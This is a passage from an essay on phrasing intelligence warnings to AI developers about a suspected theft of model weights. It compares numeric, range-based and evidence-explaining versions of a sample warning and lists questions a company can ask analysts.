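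Analysts may fear blame if a precise number seems wrong. Friedman notes that US agencies have traditionally resisted systematic scorekeeping because it could expose analysts to excessive criticism. Yet vague wording did not protect the person who wrote the Bay of Pigs report, who was still troubled in 1977 about not having insisted on figures. A record of many forecasts could also protect an analyst after one bad outcome, because critics would otherwise judge the analyst by the one case they remember.

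Recipients could also focus on the number and ignore the reasoning. There is some basis for this worry, since the DIA's readers said that percentages increased their confidence. But in the experiment by Friedman and colleagues, numbers made officials more cautious about the hostage rescue. An agency can reduce the risk by putting the number next to the main gap in the evidence, so that anyone who copies one is likely to copy the other.

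### Three new versions of the sample warning

The first version puts a number beside each likelihood term and adds a judgment about possession:

> Hackers working for State X likely (about 65%) gained access this spring to systems holding Developer Y's weights. State X is unlikely (about 25%) to have a complete, usable copy now.

An executive no longer has to guess what "likely" means or whether access implies theft. The second figure is the one to compare with the action threshold for a full response, which was 15% in the earlier example. If the agency doesn't know enough to give that figure, it could write, "We cannot estimate whether they copied anything", which would at least stop readers from assuming that they did.

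The next version separates the break-in from State X's role, and uses ranges:

> There is a 75–85% chance that someone gained access this spring to systems holding Developer Y's weights. If so, there is a 75–90% chance that they worked for State X. The ranges show how far our analysts disagree.

Multiplying the midpoints gives 0.80 × 0.825 = 0.66, so the combined claim is about as likely as before. But the executive now knows that the chance of a break-in by anyone is about 80%, which is the relevant figure for deciding whether to replace passwords. The ranges also show that no analyst puts that chance below 75%, which "moderate confidence" did not show.

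This version is harder to read, and a busy executive might multiply the wrong figures or add them. The agency could prevent this by also giving the combined 66%.

The last version has no numbers and replaces the confidence level with an explanation:

> Hackers working for State X likely gained access this spring to systems holding Developer Y's weights. We rely mainly on one report we have not been able to confirm, and we have not seen Developer Y's access logs. If the logs showed an unexplained login to those systems, we would be almost certain of a break-in. If they were complete and showed no such login, we would think a break-in unlikely.

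With this version, the security chief can immediately save the access logs and look for unexplained logins, and the chief executive learns why the agency is unsure. This version also reveals the most about the agency's evidence, so it is the hardest to clear for release. If the mention of a single report is too sensitive, the agency can delete that clause.

The last version is probably the most useful for a developer with good logs, because it leads directly to a search that could settle the matter. A developer whose logs have expired would gain more from the numbers in the first version. An agency with room for four sentences could combine the two.

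### Questions to ask when the wording cannot change

Often the company will receive the original two sentences and a telephone number. A short call could recover much of what the better versions would have told it:

- "What odds would you give, as a number?" If the analysts refuse, the company can ask whether they are nearer to 55% or to 80%.
- "What are the odds that the hackers copied the weights, and that State X can use them?" The answer may be that the agency has no idea, which is worth knowing before somebody writes "theft" on a board slide.
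- "How likely would you have thought this before you received the report?" A large change means that the evidence about this case is strong, or that the agency believes it is.
- "What is the best innocent explanation?" Analysts who have considered one can say why they rejected it. The company may also recognise it, for instance as a test by its own security staff.
- "What in our records would change your mind, and in which direction?" This tells the security team what to save and search first.
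- "Could another warning we received come from the same source?" If so, the company should not count it as confirmation.
- "Will you tell us if your estimate falls as well as if it rises?" Otherwise, an executive may keep acting on a report that the agency has since withdrawn.

Some agencies will not give a company numbers. Developer Y can then work out its own threshold and ask whether the agency's estimate is above it: "We would respond fully if the chance that State X has a usable copy were above 15%. Is it?" The analyst can answer yes or no without revealing an exact estimate or telling the company what to do. If the analyst says it is too close to tell, the company can start with the cheap measures and search its logs before it pays for the expensive ones.
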